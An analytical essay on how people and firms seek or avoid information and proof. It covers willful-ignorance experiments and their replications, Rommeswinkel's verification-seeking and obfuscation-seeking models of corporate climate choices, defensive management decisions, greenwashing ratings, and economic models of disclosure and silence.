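Choosing A without looking isn't unfair in itself, because the partner gets $3 on average from either action and A gives the chooser an extra dollar. The puzzle is why anyone who cares about the partner would not look. If the chooser values a dollar for the partner as much as a fraction a of a dollar for themselves, then in the game with conflicting interests B is worth 5 + 5a and A is worth 6 + a, so the chooser prefers B if a is more than 1/4.

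Now the chooser can decide whether to click. Without looking, the best action is A, worth 6 + 3a on average. A chooser with a above 1/4 who looks will take B in one game and A in the other, for an average of 5.5 + 5a. Looking therefore adds 2a − 0.5, which is positive because a is above 1/4. So anyone who would take B with full information should click, for the same reason that a free forecast was valuable to the firm choosing how to cut emissions. Only 5 of 19 people were selfish with full information, so we would expect about a quarter of people to have no reason to look, but 44% did not look.

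Participants who did not look never learned what they had done to their partner, so the experiment is more relevant to hidden results than the lotteries are. The behavior also fits Niehaus's altruist, who can take A and believe that the partner got $5. But participants were offered the information before they chose, so refusing it also helped them keep the extra dollar. A cleaner test would offer it after the choice, when it could no longer oblige anyone to give up the dollar.

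Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, review evidence that people often choose to look at information that does not increase their obligations. This suggests that much of the reluctance to look comes from the decision people still have to make, and it is some evidence against a general dread of knowing. But someone who has just done harm may still dread having it confirmed.

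Spiekermann suggests that some people may believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. They could then take A under uncertainty with a clear conscience and without hiding anything from themselves, though it would still be odd to think they had no obligation to spend a second finding out.

### Replications

Larson and Capra suspected that the button had affected the results. Clicking it took a small effort and delayed the payment, and people tend to judge harm caused by inaction less severely than harm caused by action. They ran the experiment again with 54 students at Emory University, half of them choosers, and replaced the button with two folders. Each chooser had to open one folder, either to see the partner's payoffs or to keep them hidden. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what.

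The result was much the same. With full information, 78% chose the fair action. When looking was optional, 53% chose not to look, and all of those people took A. In the game with conflicting interests, only 22% chose the fair action. The groups were tiny, but the replication makes it harder to attribute the result to the click. Unlike in the original experiment, most of the people who looked and found that interests conflicted also took the selfish action.

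Other researchers have since repeated the experiment many times. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. Dana, Weber and Kuang's original experiment found a drop of about 36 points, which seems to be unusually large.

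The British Psychological Society notes that the analysis covered 22 articles, eight of them unpublished. Including unpublished work helps offset journals' preference for striking results. According to Medical Xpress (2023), people who chose to look were 7 points more generous than people who received the information by default. This is probably because more generous people are more likely to look. The participants all came from laboratories in the United States or Western Europe or from online platforms, so the averages may not hold elsewhere.

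Grossman and Hua found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) chose not to look in 14 articles that used versions of the same game, almost exactly the share that Dana, Weber and Kuang found. But the share ranged from 16% to 73% between studies. People looked more often when looking was cheaper or when being fair cost them less.

Less predictable details also had large effects. Putting the question of whether to look and the choice of action on separate screens substantially reduced ignorance in one recent experiment, but made almost no difference in an earlier one. Asking participants what they thought others would do greatly reduced ignorance. Some researchers found no effect of willful ignorance in Norwegian samples, when the money went to charity, or in games that depended on trust. The average may therefore not apply to donors, although other experiments with charitable gifts did replicate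 the original finding.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Grossman and Hua cite work on refugee aid and environmentally friendly behavior in which people avoided morally relevant information. A 2025 article on whether eating meat leads people to avoid information about its harms had mixed results, and its conclusions depended on details of the experimental design.

### How much of it is a wish not to know

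Many people who don't look may have no feelings about the information. They may be in a hurry or have misread the instructions. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tried to measure this with 4,626 participants, most recruited online, by comparing the usual game with one in which the chooser decides the pay of two strangers. In the second game, acting fairly costs the chooser nothing, so wanting to see themselves as fair gives them no reason to avoid the information. If they still don't look, they must have some other reason.

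Exley and Kessler then removed other possible reasons. In one variation, the first stranger got the same amount whatever the chooser did, so there was no longer a conflict between the two strangers. In another, participants also had to say whether they wanted the information before they could choose an action. One of their studies included all of these versions:

| Version of the game | Share who did not look |
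|---|---|
| The chooser's own money is at stake | 65% |
| Only strangers' money is at stake | 52% |
| Only strangers' money, with no conflict between them | 45% |
| The same, but people must first decide whether to look | 20% |

The 13-point difference between the first two rows estimates the share of people who avoided the information to protect their self-image. Across four studies, Exley and Kessler attribute between 19% and 34% of the avoidance to this motive. Comparing the share who don't look with the share who are selfish when informed, as above for the original experiment, would have given 51% to 56% in their three online studies. That comparison is unreliable because generous people may fail to look out of laziness, and selfish people may avoid looking to feel better about their selfishness.

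The fall from 52% to 45% in this study could be chance, but another study found a similar and larger fall, which makes a real effect more believable. The fall suggests that a few people dislike choosing between strangers, or dislike learning that the best outcome is unavailable. The biggest change, from 45% to 20%, came from asking people whether they wanted to look. Exley and Kessler suggest that the question helped people who were confused, inattentive or lazy. Yet when these people received the information automatically, over 90% chose the action that was better for the other participant in the version without conflict, so they weren't indifferent to others.

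The online participants earned about a dollar for five minutes' work and may have been unusually careless. Among 222 undergraduates who played for larger sums, self-image explained 34% of the avoidance, the highest of the four estimates. Larson and Capra's students also had to make an active choice, and more than half still chose ignorance. Even so, most people who fail to look in these experiments probably don't want ignorance enough to pay for it. The same may be true of the many donors who never compare charities. Their failure to do research is weak evidence that they are protecting a belief, since some might look if asked directly.

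Offering information may make people want it. Eliaz and Schotter considered whether students bought information because the experiment seemed to suggest that it must be useful. They replied that almost nobody bought it when it was offered after students had chosen, although the suggestion was the same. This is a reasonable reply for their own experiment, but results in the later work changed with the wording and screens, which shows how much an offer can influence people's answers.

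### Donors who can buy information

In *Truth in giving* (2011), Christina Fong and Felix Oberholzer-Gee let participants divide money with a real poor person and pay to learn more about the recipient. About a third paid. They mostly used the information to give less to types of recipient they liked less, and total giving fell so much that every type ended up worse off. As in Niehaus's model, better information for donors did not lead to more help for the poor, though here the donors had chosen to buy the information.

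In a laboratory experiment reported in *Making an impact?* (2019), Laura Metzger and Isabel Günther let donors buy different kinds of information before giving. Few donors became well informed, and donors were more interested in who would receive the money than in how much good the aid would do, perhaps simply because they care who gets it. Someone who wants to help orphans, for example, can use information about recipients even if it doesn't cover impact.

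In both experiments, the information came before the gift and could change it. Donors may have paid because they planned to use the information, or declined because they thought it wouldn't change their decision. The experiments therefore don't show whether donors would pay for a report after giving, or pay to stop one from arriving. Charities do send such reports, but a donor who reads one may be deciding whether to give again.

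### Choosing among acts with hidden results

Most of these studies offer people information, either for a price or for free. Few test how people choose between two actions when the result of one will stay unknown. The firm faces this choice when it compares buying energy certificates, whose exact effect it will never learn, with making its own production more efficient.

The closest experiment is in *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making*. Its first part gave 22 adults $15 each and had them choose on each trial whether to gamble. The experimenters varied whether participants could see advance information that predicted the lottery's outcome but could not change it. People gambled more when the information was available, so their attitude to information affected their choices, and the experimenters did not have to ask what they would pay for it. But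 these were again lotteries with money at stake for the participants themselves, and the advance information only let them learn the outcome sooner.

A direct test could offer donors two gifts, such as Niehaus's farm animals and bed nets, and tell everyone the same odds of success. One group would later receive a report on both gifts, and the other a report only on the nets. Donors could not get the missing report any other way and would not give again. If the second group chose animals more often than the first, that would suggest that people value the freedom to believe the best, while choosing nets more often would suggest that they value finding out. The experimenters would also have to make sure that donors did not take the missing report as a sign that the animals work badly.

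## Wanting to be able to prove a good result

The donors in Alaoui's and Niehaus's models care about what they themselves will know or believe. A firm that pays to cut emissions may care more about what it can show to others. Its customers and investors may doubt any reduction it cannot prove, and regulators may object if it claims one anyway. Rommeswinkel notes that in 2023 the European Parliament planned to ban generic environmental claims made without proof. He models a firm that expects such doubts and allows for them when it chooses an act.

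### The best proof

The firm chooses an act without knowing the state. It then receives whatever proofs exist in the true state and shows its stakeholders the most favorable one. The stakeholders are hostile by assumption, and they credit the firm with only the worst result that the proof has not ruled out.

A *verifiable event* is a set of states that the firm can later prove contains the true state, whenever it does. Suppose the firm will have price quotes from sellers of offsets. A low quote proves that offsets are plentiful, so the event {s, t} is verifiable. The set of all three states is always verifiable, because everybody knows that one of them is true. Proving only this event is the same as having no proof.

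The *best proof* in a state is the smallest verifiable event that contains that state. With the quotes, the best proof is {s, t} if the true state is s or t, and {s, t, w} if it is w. The firm values an act a at

U(a) = Σₓ μ(x) · min { u(a(y)) : y ∈ B(x) },

where μ(x) is the probability of state x, B(x) is the best proof in that state, and u(a(y)) is the utility of what the act achieves in state y. In other words, the firm finds the worst result consistent with its best proof in each state, and then averages these worst results over the states. This is verification seeking. Rommeswinkel has called the rule both verification utility and, more recently, certification utility.

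The probabilities are again 0.55 for s, 0.05 for t and 0.40 for w, and utility equals megatons avoided. If the firm will be unable to prove anything, it can never rule out w, where trees and certificates each avoid only 10 megatons, so it values both at 10. Efficiency avoids 40 megatons in every state, so the firm chooses it, although it expects trees to avoid 46. It would choose Efficiency even if it thought the chance of scarcity was one in a million, because the worst result it could not rule out with trees or certificates would still be 10 megatons.

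Now suppose that the firm will have the quotes. With probability 0.6 it will be able to prove {s, t}, and otherwise it will have no proof:

- Trees: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 46
- Certificates: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40
- Efficiency: 40

The firm plants trees. Its best act is now worth 46 instead of 40, so it would pay up to 6 for the quotes. A firm that maximizes expected utility would plant trees with or without the quotes, so it would pay nothing for them. Certificates avoid 42 megatons on average but are worth only 40 to the verification seeker, because it can prove only 60 of the 100 megatons they avoid in state t.

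### Which proofs go together

Suppose that a study can also show that buying certificates does not push other electricity users toward dirtier power. The study rules out s, so {t, w} becomes verifiable. If the true state is t, the firm can show the study together with a low quote, which rules out w and leaves only t. In general, a firm that can prove E and can prove F can prove that both are true, so verifiable events are closed under intersection. The firm therefore always has a single best proof, whichever act it chose, which is to show everything it has, because removing states from an event can never make its worst result worse.

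Rommeswinkel takes this notion of proof from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements enforced by courts. Bull and Watson (2004), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, describe two parties who both know what happened and a court that sees only the documents they choose to present. Some documents exist only in some states. For example, a debtor has a receipt or a canceled check only if she paid her debt. A friend may be willing to testify that she paid whether or not she did, so the testimony proves nothing. Each party can present as many of its documents as it likes, so proofs can be combined.

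Being able to prove an event when it is true does not mean being able to disprove it when it is false. A high quote does not prove that offsets are scarce, because the firm may have asked only expensive sellers. In Rommeswinkel's own version, the firm shows the certificates it has bought, and a small number does not prove that no more were for sale. So {s, t} is verifiable but its complement, {w}, is not.

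Stakeholders might try to infer the state from what the firm fails to show. If it produces no low quote, they might conclude that there was none. Courts sometimes reason this way. Bull and Watson mention a man named Simons, whom the state accused of selling spirits without a license. He did not produce one, and the court took that as enough to conclude that he had none. The inference was reasonable because anyone in his position would have shown a license if he had one.

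But the firm may have a reason to hide a document. Suppose it could also fund a tree nursery, which avoids 20 megatons if offsets are plentiful and 90 if they are scarce. If stakeholders took the absence of a low quote as proof of scarcity, a firm that had funded the nursery would hide its low quotes and take credit for 90 megatons in every state. Stakeholders therefore cannot treat its silence as proof of scarcity. The nursery avoids 48 megatons on average, more than trees, but it is worth only 20 to the firm because the firm can never prove more than that.

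Bull and Watson prove a general result of this kind for contracts. A contract can pay one party more in state a than in state b only if that party can present something in a that it cannot present in b, or the other party can present something in b that it cannot present in a. The difference would disappear if each side could force the other to hand over every document it had. The absence of a low quote would then prove scarcity, and the nursery would be worth 48. But Bull and Watson think courts can rarely enforce such a rule, because a court can't tell whether a party is hiding a document or never had it.

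The model also assumes that the firm can prove the same events whichever act it chooses. This is a limitation because people often choose an act for the evidence it will produce, as when a charity picks a program that is easy to monitor. Rommeswinkel gives two reasons for the assumption. If an observer already knew which proofs came with each act, there would be almost nothing left to analyze. If the observer had to infer them from the firm's choices, almost any behavior would fit the model.

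### Why more proof never hurts

When a firm can prove more events, its best proof in each state stays the same or shrinks to a smaller set. The worst result in the smaller set is at least as good as the worst in the larger one. The value of every act therefore rises or stays the same, and so does the value of the best act. The table shows this for the firm.

| What the firm can prove | Trees | Certificates | Efficiency |
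|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| {s, t}, with the quotes | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| {s, t}, {t, w} and {t}, with the quotes and the study | 46 | 42 | 40 |
| Every state | 46 | 42 | 40 |

The last row is the expected utility of each act. If the firm can prove everything, the worst result consistent with its proof is the actual result, so a verification seeker values each act at its expected utility. A verification seeker never values an act above its expected utility.

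In Good's theorem, free information helps only by changing what the firm does, but here it raises the value of a given act even if the firm does nothing differently. The value of planting trees rises from 10 to 46 because of documents that will arrive after the planting.

One proof can also make another more valuable. Suppose that s and t each have a probability of 0.3 and w still has 0.4. If the firm will have only the study, it can never rule out w, so it chooses Efficiency and the study is worth nothing. If it will have only the quotes, it plants trees, which are worth 46. If it will have both, it buys certificates, which are worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 52, so the study adds 6.

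### Other reasons to prefer a sure result

A firm may pick Efficiency only because it is risk-averse. One way to tell is to see whether it switches to trees when the quotes become available. A risk-neutral verification seeker does, while the risk-averse firm described earlier, which maximizes the expected square root of the megatons, chooses Efficiency with or without the quotes.

In the model, risk aversion depends on the curvature of u and the preference for verifiability depends on which events are verifiable. Rommeswinkel shows that either can change without the other. He describes risk aversion as a dislike of being uncertain, before the choice, about results that everybody will be able to verify, and the preference for verifiability as a dislike of uncertainty that remains afterwards. A risk-neutral verification seeker would value a publicly drawn lottery at its average. The test with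 the quotes is imperfect because a firm may have both motives. For example, a verification seeker with square-root utility would choose Efficiency with or without the quotes, and so would look only risk-averse.

Curiosity is easier to separate from a wish for proof, at least when the proof is for someone else. If an insider told the firm in confidence which state was true, a curious firm would be satisfied, but a verification seeker would gain nothing because it could not show what it had learned. The verification seeker would value a sealed report that it could pass on to stakeholders unopened. It also gains nothing from proof of failure. If it has planted trees and offsets turn out to be scarce, a document proving w would leave its credit at 10 megatons. Rommeswinkel and colleagues' gardener, by contrast, liked knowing the variety of her seeds whether the harvest was good or bad.

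The lottery experiments are poor evidence about verification seeking, since the participants had nobody to show anything to. The difference between wanting to know about a good result and wanting to be able to prove it shrinks if the chooser wants to prove it only to herself. A donor who counts only the good she can be certain of having done needs to know the result, and knowing it also gives her the proof she wants.

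Suppose the firm could find out before choosing whether offsets were plentiful, but could never prove it to anyone. A firm that maximizes expected utility would still gain 12 (58 instead of 46). A verification seeker would gain nothing, because without proof it would choose Efficiency whatever it learned. The quotes, by contrast, come too late to help the expected-utility maximizer, but expecting to have them changes the verification seeker's choice.

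One could object that verification seeking is just expected utility applied to the wrong quantity. If customers pay the firm for each megaton it can prove, then a firm that maximizes its expected revenue will follow Rommeswinkel's formula exactly. This is not irrational, and the model allows for it. The formula departs from expected utility only when one defines the consequences as the megatons actually avoided.

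### Defensive decisions

Rommeswinkel gives Apple as an example of a verification seeker, because it chose nature-based carbon removal, such as tree planting, in the United Nations' Race to Zero campaign. One company's choice is weak evidence, since Apple may have expected trees to do the most good. Surveys of managers are better evidence of how often people in organizations pass over the option they think best for one that is easier to defend.

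*C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"; Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. It calls a decision *defensive* if a manager thinks one option is best for the organization but chooses another to protect themselves. One of its examples is a manager who has already decided what to do but hires consultants anyway, to have someone to blame if the decision turns out badly.

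The managers reported that, on average, 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty percent reported at least one such decision, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive. Artinger and colleagues think these figures are probably too low. People may not like to admit such decisions even in an anonymous survey, and managers forwarded the invitation down the hierarchy, so anyone who feared embarrassing answers from subordinates could have chosen not to pass it on. But managers who were unhappy with the organization may have been more eager to take part.

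This resembles the firm that chooses Efficiency when it expects trees to do more. Artinger and colleagues also distinguish defensive decisions from risk aversion, as Rommeswinkel does for verification seeking. They point to investors before the 2008 financial crisis who took too much risk to avoid blame, buying assets they thought overvalued because everyone else was buying them.

But an investor who followed the crowd had an excuse, which is different from proof of a good result. The consultants' report is an excuse too. It doesn't rule out any state of the world, so it would be worth nothing to Rommeswinkel's firm. People who judge a manager often consider whether the decision was reasonable, but the model doesn't account for this because its stakeholders look only at results.

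Many of the managers' examples have little to do with proof. Of the 298 relevant examples, 35% involved avoiding conflict and 19% involved giving in to superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague who was likely to harm the team, to avoid a confrontation. Another, under pressure from above, gave a job to an internal candidate over a better-qualified outsider. Neither choice gave the manager better evidence of having done well. The survey is therefore consistent with verification seeking but doesn't test it. A test would have to keep the options the same and vary only what the managers could later document.

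Managers reported making fewer defensive decisions in teams that tried to learn from failure instead of looking for someone to blame (a correlation of −0.31). This fits the idea that people seek proof because they face a hostile audience. But the managers described both their teams and their decisions in the same questionnaire, and those who had just admitted to many defensive decisions may have described their teams more harshly to justify them.

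Medicine may fit the model better. According to a survey that Artinger and colleagues cite, 93% of American doctors practice some form of defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary scans. A clear scan rules out a disease, and the doctor can show it to a patient or a court. But these doctors may still be maximizing expected utility if they take the cost of a lawsuit into account. Most of the German managers did not see legal consequences as an important reason for their defensive decisions.

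Philanthropists may feel a similar pull even when nobody can sue or fire them. Christiano (2013), in *The efficiency of modern philanthropy*, argues that a desire for self-validation and social approval can lead donors to choose what will look good in retrospect over what will do the most good. He thinks projects with distant or hard-to-measure results suffer most. The certification formula predicts this for a donor who will never have proof that such a project worked, although his argument is not itself evidence that donors behave this way.

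In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis use data on insurance plans, among other evidence, to study public officials who fear that a decision may harm them personally. Some choose an option other than the one that would serve the public, and others do nothing. Verification seeking can explain the choice of another option if that option is easier to justify by its results. It explains inaction less well, since an official who does nothing usually has no good result to prove and may only want to make sure that nobody can prove a bad one.

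## Wanting a bad result to stay unprovable

A firm that has bought energy certificates may not want proof of what they achieved, and may only hope that nobody else finds any. If a journalist or a campaign group finds evidence about the market, the firm wants to be able to answer that its certificates may still have done a great deal of good. Rommeswinkel calls a firm obfuscation-seeking if it chooses its acts so that it can give this answer.

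### The best excuse

In this model an opponent holds the proofs. The firm chooses an act, and the opponent then brings the best proof that exists in the true state, meaning the smallest verifiable event that contains it. The firm replies by pointing to the best result that the proof has not ruled out, and gets credit for that result. It therefore values an act a at

U(a) = Σₓ μ(x) · max { u(a(y)) : y ∈ B(x) }.

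This is the formula for verification seeking with a maximum in place of the minimum.

Suppose nobody will ever be able to prove which state is true. The firm can then always point to t, where certificates avoid 100 megatons, so it values them at 100, compared with 70 for trees and 40 for efficiency. It buys certificates, although it gives t a probability of only 0.05, and it would still buy them if it thought the chance of t was one in a million. Rommeswinkel regards this as greenwashing because the firm pays for something it doesn't expect to work well and emphasizes the state in which it would.

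The altruist in Niehaus's model follows the same rule once he has made his gift, since he believes the best result that the evidence has not ruled out. But he needs to avoid bad evidence himself, while an obfuscation-seeking firm only needs to keep it from others. A report that the animals did little good would spoil the altruist's satisfaction, but it would not trouble the firm as long as it stayed confidential.

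Verification seeking and obfuscation seeking are mirror images, because reversing the signs of all the utilities turns a maximum into a minimum. The largest of 60, 100 and 10, for example, is minus the smallest of −60, −100 and −10. The reversed utilities are those of the opponent, who wants the firm to have achieved as little as possible. He is a verification seeker, because he gets credit only for what he can prove. Without proof, he can establish only that the certificates avoided at most 100 megatons. The firm picks the act that leaves him with the weakest case. Rommeswinkel notes that verification seeking can also be seen as an attempt to frustrate a nitpicker who always points to the possibility of a bad result.

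More proof never lowers the value of an act for a verification seeker and never raises it for an obfuscation seeker. An obfuscation seeker values every act at or above its expected utility, and at exactly its expected utility if the opponent can prove every state.

### Which proofs do the damage

Suppose a campaign group can collect price quotes from sellers of offsets, and low quotes prove {s, t}. The verification seeker was willing to pay up to 6 for such quotes, but the obfuscation seeker does not care about them. If offsets are plentiful, the quotes leave t open, and the firm points to t. If offsets are scarce, the group has no low quotes to collect, and the firm again points to t. Certificates are still worth 100.

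Now suppose a public register lists everything on sale and its price. When offsets are scarce, the register proves {w}, and the firm has to admit that it avoided only 10 megatons. With both {s, t} and {w} verifiable, the values are:

- Trees: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 46
- Certificates: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64
- Efficiency: 40

The firm still buys certificates, but they are worth 64 to it instead of 100. It would give up as much as 36 to prevent the register from being created, while a firm that maximizes expected utility would give up nothing.

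Suppose it also became possible to prove s, through a study showing that certificate purchases pushed other users toward dirtier power. The firm could then no longer claim 100 megatons in the state it thinks most likely. The expected value of certificates would fall to 0.55 × 60 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 42, and the firm would plant trees instead.

| What the opponent can prove | Trees | Certificates | Efficiency |
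|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 100 | 40 |
| {s, t} | 70 | 100 | 40 |
| {s, t} and {w} | 46 | 64 | 40 |
| {s, t}, {w} and {s} | 46 | 42 | 40 |
| Every state | 46 | 42 | 40 |

Rommeswinkel's example goes wrong on this point. He describes a firm that expects opponents to be able to prove only {s, t}, and writes that it will turn to Efficiency if scarcity is likely enough, but by his formula it never will. When offsets are scarce, the opponent cannot prove it, so the firm can still point to t, and certificates remain worth 100 however likely scarcity is. The switch requires that {w} be provable too, because an obfuscation seeker is disciplined by evidence that things went badly, not by evidence that they could have gone well. If q is the probability of w, certificates are then worth 100 − 90q, which falls below 40 when q is more than 2/3. The slip doesn't affect his theorems, but it matters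 to anyone using the example to predict what a company will do.

A taste for risk could produce similar choices. If a firm's utility rose with the sixth power of the megatons, it would buy certificates for the small chance of 100, and expected utility would fully explain its behavior. But it would buy them with or without the register and the study, whereas a risk-neutral obfuscation seeker changes its choice when the proofs become available.

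### Greenwashing

Rommeswinkel based his account of greenwashing partly on the 2023 edition of a report by the NewClimate Institute, a German think tank that rates the climate plans of large companies. Most of the companies it examined that year relied on renewable energy certificates to offset their emissions, and few used nature-based removal such as tree planting. NewClimate rated 15 of the 24 companies' strategies as having low or very low integrity.

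Later ratings are not much better. NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) examines 20 companies in technology, fashion, food and car manufacturing. None reached "reasonable" or "high" integrity, though a few, including H&M Group, Stellantis and Apple, reached "moderate". The institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026) covers four editions and 55 companies, and reports that none has ever earned a high overall rating. Frederic Hans, a researcher at the institute, complains that companies have a lot of flexibility in how they present their data.

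In one respect the companies have become harder to judge. The monitor's 2024 edition estimated that the companies it covered were on course to cut their emissions by a median of 30% from 2019 levels. *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (Carbon Market Watch, 2025) reports that the researchers could not update that figure a year later, largely because of confusing and misleading accounting. For example, companies mixed up cuts in emissions with carbon stored in land, and disclosed too little about what their targets covered. The researchers' position is close to that of an opponent who has looked for a proof and not found one. Carbon Market Watch, which produces the monitor with NewClimate, also blames the lack of standard scientific benchmarks, so the companies are not solely responsible for the difficulty.

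Larger samples give a similar impression. Of the 1,957 listed companies in Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026*, 64% have a net-zero target. Among companies with such targets, 78% now have a plan for meeting them, but only 11% meet all seven of the tracker's minimum criteria for integrity, up from 7% a year earlier. Among the 50 largest companies, more were weakening or dropping their targets than strengthening them. Some narrowed the emissions that a target covers, and others began to describe a commitment as an aspiration. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) describes how companies announce targets with fanfare and revise them quietly. Proof of what a company emitted is less of a threat if the company can redefine its target afterwards.

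These figures are consistent with obfuscation seeking, but don't establish it. The ratings measure how clear and credible a company's plans are, not why they are unclear. Careful accounts cost money, and a company that doesn't care about its emissions will keep poor ones. Energy certificates may also be popular because they are easy to buy, and because common accounting rules let a company that holds enough of them report its electricity as emission-free. A company that can do this needs no excuse for its electricity emissions. Comparing what companies buy before and after somebody gains the power to prove a bad result would give better evidence. Some companies, including Google and Microsoft, have also begun to match their electricity use with clean power hour by hour, which leaves them less room for excuses than annual certificates do.

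### A rival account of greenwashing

Economists who study corporate responsibility usually model greenwashing differently. In Wu, Zhang and Xie's (2020) *Bad Greenwashing, Good Greenwashing*, some firms care only about profit, and others also care about the social good. Consumers want to buy from responsible firms but cannot tell the two types apart directly, so they judge each firm by the part of its behavior they can see.

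Suppose a shoe company can spend money on recycled boxes, which customers see, and on safer factories abroad, which they don't. A company that cares about its workers would do both, while one that cares only about profit may buy only the boxes, so that customers assume the factories are safe too. Wu and colleagues find that a profit-driven firm has an incentive to do this when transparency is low. Consumers then make worse-informed purchases, but total spending on good causes rises because the profit-driven firm pays for the boxes. When transparency is high enough, the pretense stops working. A responsible firm may then spend extra on visible projects to keep the profit-driven firm from imitating it, and this extra spending shrinks as transparency rises further.

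*Greenwashing Under Competition* adds advertising to a model of this kind, so a profit-driven firm can greenwash with messages as well as with visible projects. It does so when advertising strongly influences consumers. When the influence is moderate, the responsible firm overspends to set itself apart, and when it is weak, the two kinds of firm behave differently without that overspending.

In these models, a greenwashing firm spends on what people can see. In Rommeswinkel's model, it spends on something whose failure nobody can prove, and a firm that prefers visible results is trying to demonstrate real achievements. The same company can therefore be classified in opposite ways. If the shoe company advertises its boxes and neglects its factories, Wu and colleagues would call it a greenwasher, but in Rommeswinkel's model it looks like a verification seeker if judged only by its choice of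 a project with a visible result.

The two accounts disagree because they treat different things as the result. Rommeswinkel's firm has a fixed budget for one goal, avoiding carbon dioxide. The shoe company has several goals to choose from, and the boxes don't prove any result beyond the boxes themselves. Rommeswinkel considers it an advantage that his account needs no information about what consumers believe, since an analyst can work from the firm's choices alone. But this means taking the audience's reaction as given. In the model of Wu and colleagues, consumers form their own opinion, and a firm greenwashes because of the opinion it expects them to form.

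### What the audience makes of silence

Rommeswinkel's audience never forms an opinion in this sense. It grants the worst remaining result if the firm has to supply the proof and the best if an opponent has to, however unlikely that result is. This can be seen as a burden-of-proof rule, like the one under which a court acquits a defendant unless the prosecutor proves the charge.

Unlike courts, most audiences may draw conclusions from what they are not shown. Economists have studied such conclusions since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what is now the standard argument. Suppose the firm has bought certificates, and its customers agree with it about the probabilities and know that it has a report proving exactly how many megatons it avoided. If the firm keeps the report to itself, customers might begin by assuming the average, 42. But a firm that had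 avoided 100 megatons would have published, so silence rules out 100, and the average of the remaining results is about 39. A firm that had avoided 60 would then publish too, because 60 is better than 39. Only a firm that had avoided 10 megatons would stay silent, so customers take silence to mean 10. Economists call this *unravelling*, because secrecy breaks down one result at a time, starting with the best.

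If the customers know that a hostile campaign group has the report, the argument is reversed. The group would publish a result of 10. Once customers can rule out 10 because the group is silent, the average of the other results is about 63, so the group would publish 60 too. If it publishes nothing, the firm must have avoided 100.

These are the same readings of silence as in Rommeswinkel's two models. They are reasonable here only because customers are certain that the report exists. Given that certainty, customers end up believing the truth no matter who holds the report, so the certificates earn an average credit of 42 and trees earn 46. The firm plants trees, as it would if it maximized expected utility. So the argument that best justifies an extreme reading of silence also removes the reason to seek or avoid proof.

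The accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that proof may not exist, so a silent firm may be hiding something or may have nothing to show. The audience can't tell which. Suppose the firm gets the report only half the time. It publishes a result of 60 or 100 and hides a result of 10, so it is silent in 70% of cases, and the average result when it is silent is about 33 megatons. If the campaign group gets the report half the time instead, it publishes only a result of 10, and the average result when it is silent is about 50 megatons. A sensible customer who sees silence would therefore expect a result well inside the extremes of 10 and 100.

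The average credit is 42 in both cases, because beliefs that follow the odds are right on average. So a firm gains nothing, on average, from being able to hide a result if its customers see what it chose and form beliefs this way. A departure from expected utility requires dropping an assumption, and the natural one is that customers see the choice. For example, a customer may know that a company pays for offsets without knowing whether it bought good ones.

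### When the audience cannot see the choice

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018), in *Disclosure and Choice*, study an agent who picks a project that an observer cannot see. The agent might be a manager choosing investments while the stock market watches the firm, or a politician choosing policies before an election. Later the agent may get proof of the exact result, which he can publish or hide. The observer then makes the best possible estimate of the result from whatever has come out, and the agent wants this estimate to be high.

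One of their examples translates easily to emissions. A firm can either avoid 4 megatons for certain or take a gamble that avoids 0 or 6 with even odds. The sure project is better, since the gamble avoids only 3 megatons on average. Suppose the firm cares only about what customers believe and gets proof of the result one time in four.

If customers expect the firm to take the sure project, they give it credit for 4 when it publishes nothing. Suppose it secretly takes the gamble instead. If it has no proof, or has proof of 0 and hides it, it still gets credit for 4. If it has proof of 6, it publishes the proof and gets credit for 6. Its average credit is 4.25, so it has a reason to gamble, and customers who understand this will stop expecting the sure project. Once they expect the gamble, they give a silent firm credit for only about 2.6, and the firm's average credit falls to 3. Switching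 back to the sure project would earn it slightly less, about 2.9, because three times in four it could not prove that it had switched. So the firm keeps gambling, although everybody, including the firm, would be better off if it took the sure 4.

Facing an informed opponent has the opposite effect. Suppose the gamble now avoids either 0 or 10 megatons, for an average of 5 against the sure project's 4, and the campaign group is the one that gets proof one time in four. If customers expect the gamble, they credit the firm with about 5.7 when the group is silent. The firm would then earn an average credit of about 5.3 by secretly taking the sure project, compared with 5 from the gamble, so customers cannot go on expecting the gamble. If customers expect the sure project, they credit the firm with 4 when the group is silent. A secret gamble would then earn an average of only 3.5, because the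 group publishes a result of 0 and hides a result of 10. The firm therefore takes the sure project and avoids 4 megatons instead of an average of 5.

A firm that controls the proof of its results can publish a good result and say nothing about a bad one. This limits how much credit it can lose, which makes risk attractive. A well-informed opponent makes risk unattractive by publishing the firm's bad results and withholding the good ones, which limits how much credit the firm can gain.

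Rommeswinkel's firms show the opposite inclinations when they face the same choices with the same one-in-four chance of proof. A verification seeker who gambles on 0 or 10 gets credit for 5 on average when there is proof and for 0 when there isn't, for an overall average of 1.25. An obfuscation seeker who takes the same gamble gets 5 on average when the opponent has proof and 10 when he doesn't, for an overall average of 8.75.

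| Who may have proof | The gamble | Better on average | Choice if the audience assumes the worst (firm's proof) or the best (opponent's proof) | Choice if the audience estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 0 or 6 | Sure 4 | Sure 4 | Gamble |
| The firm | 0 or 10 | Gamble | Sure 4 | Gamble |
| An opponent | 0 or 6 | Sure 4 | Gamble | Sure 4 |
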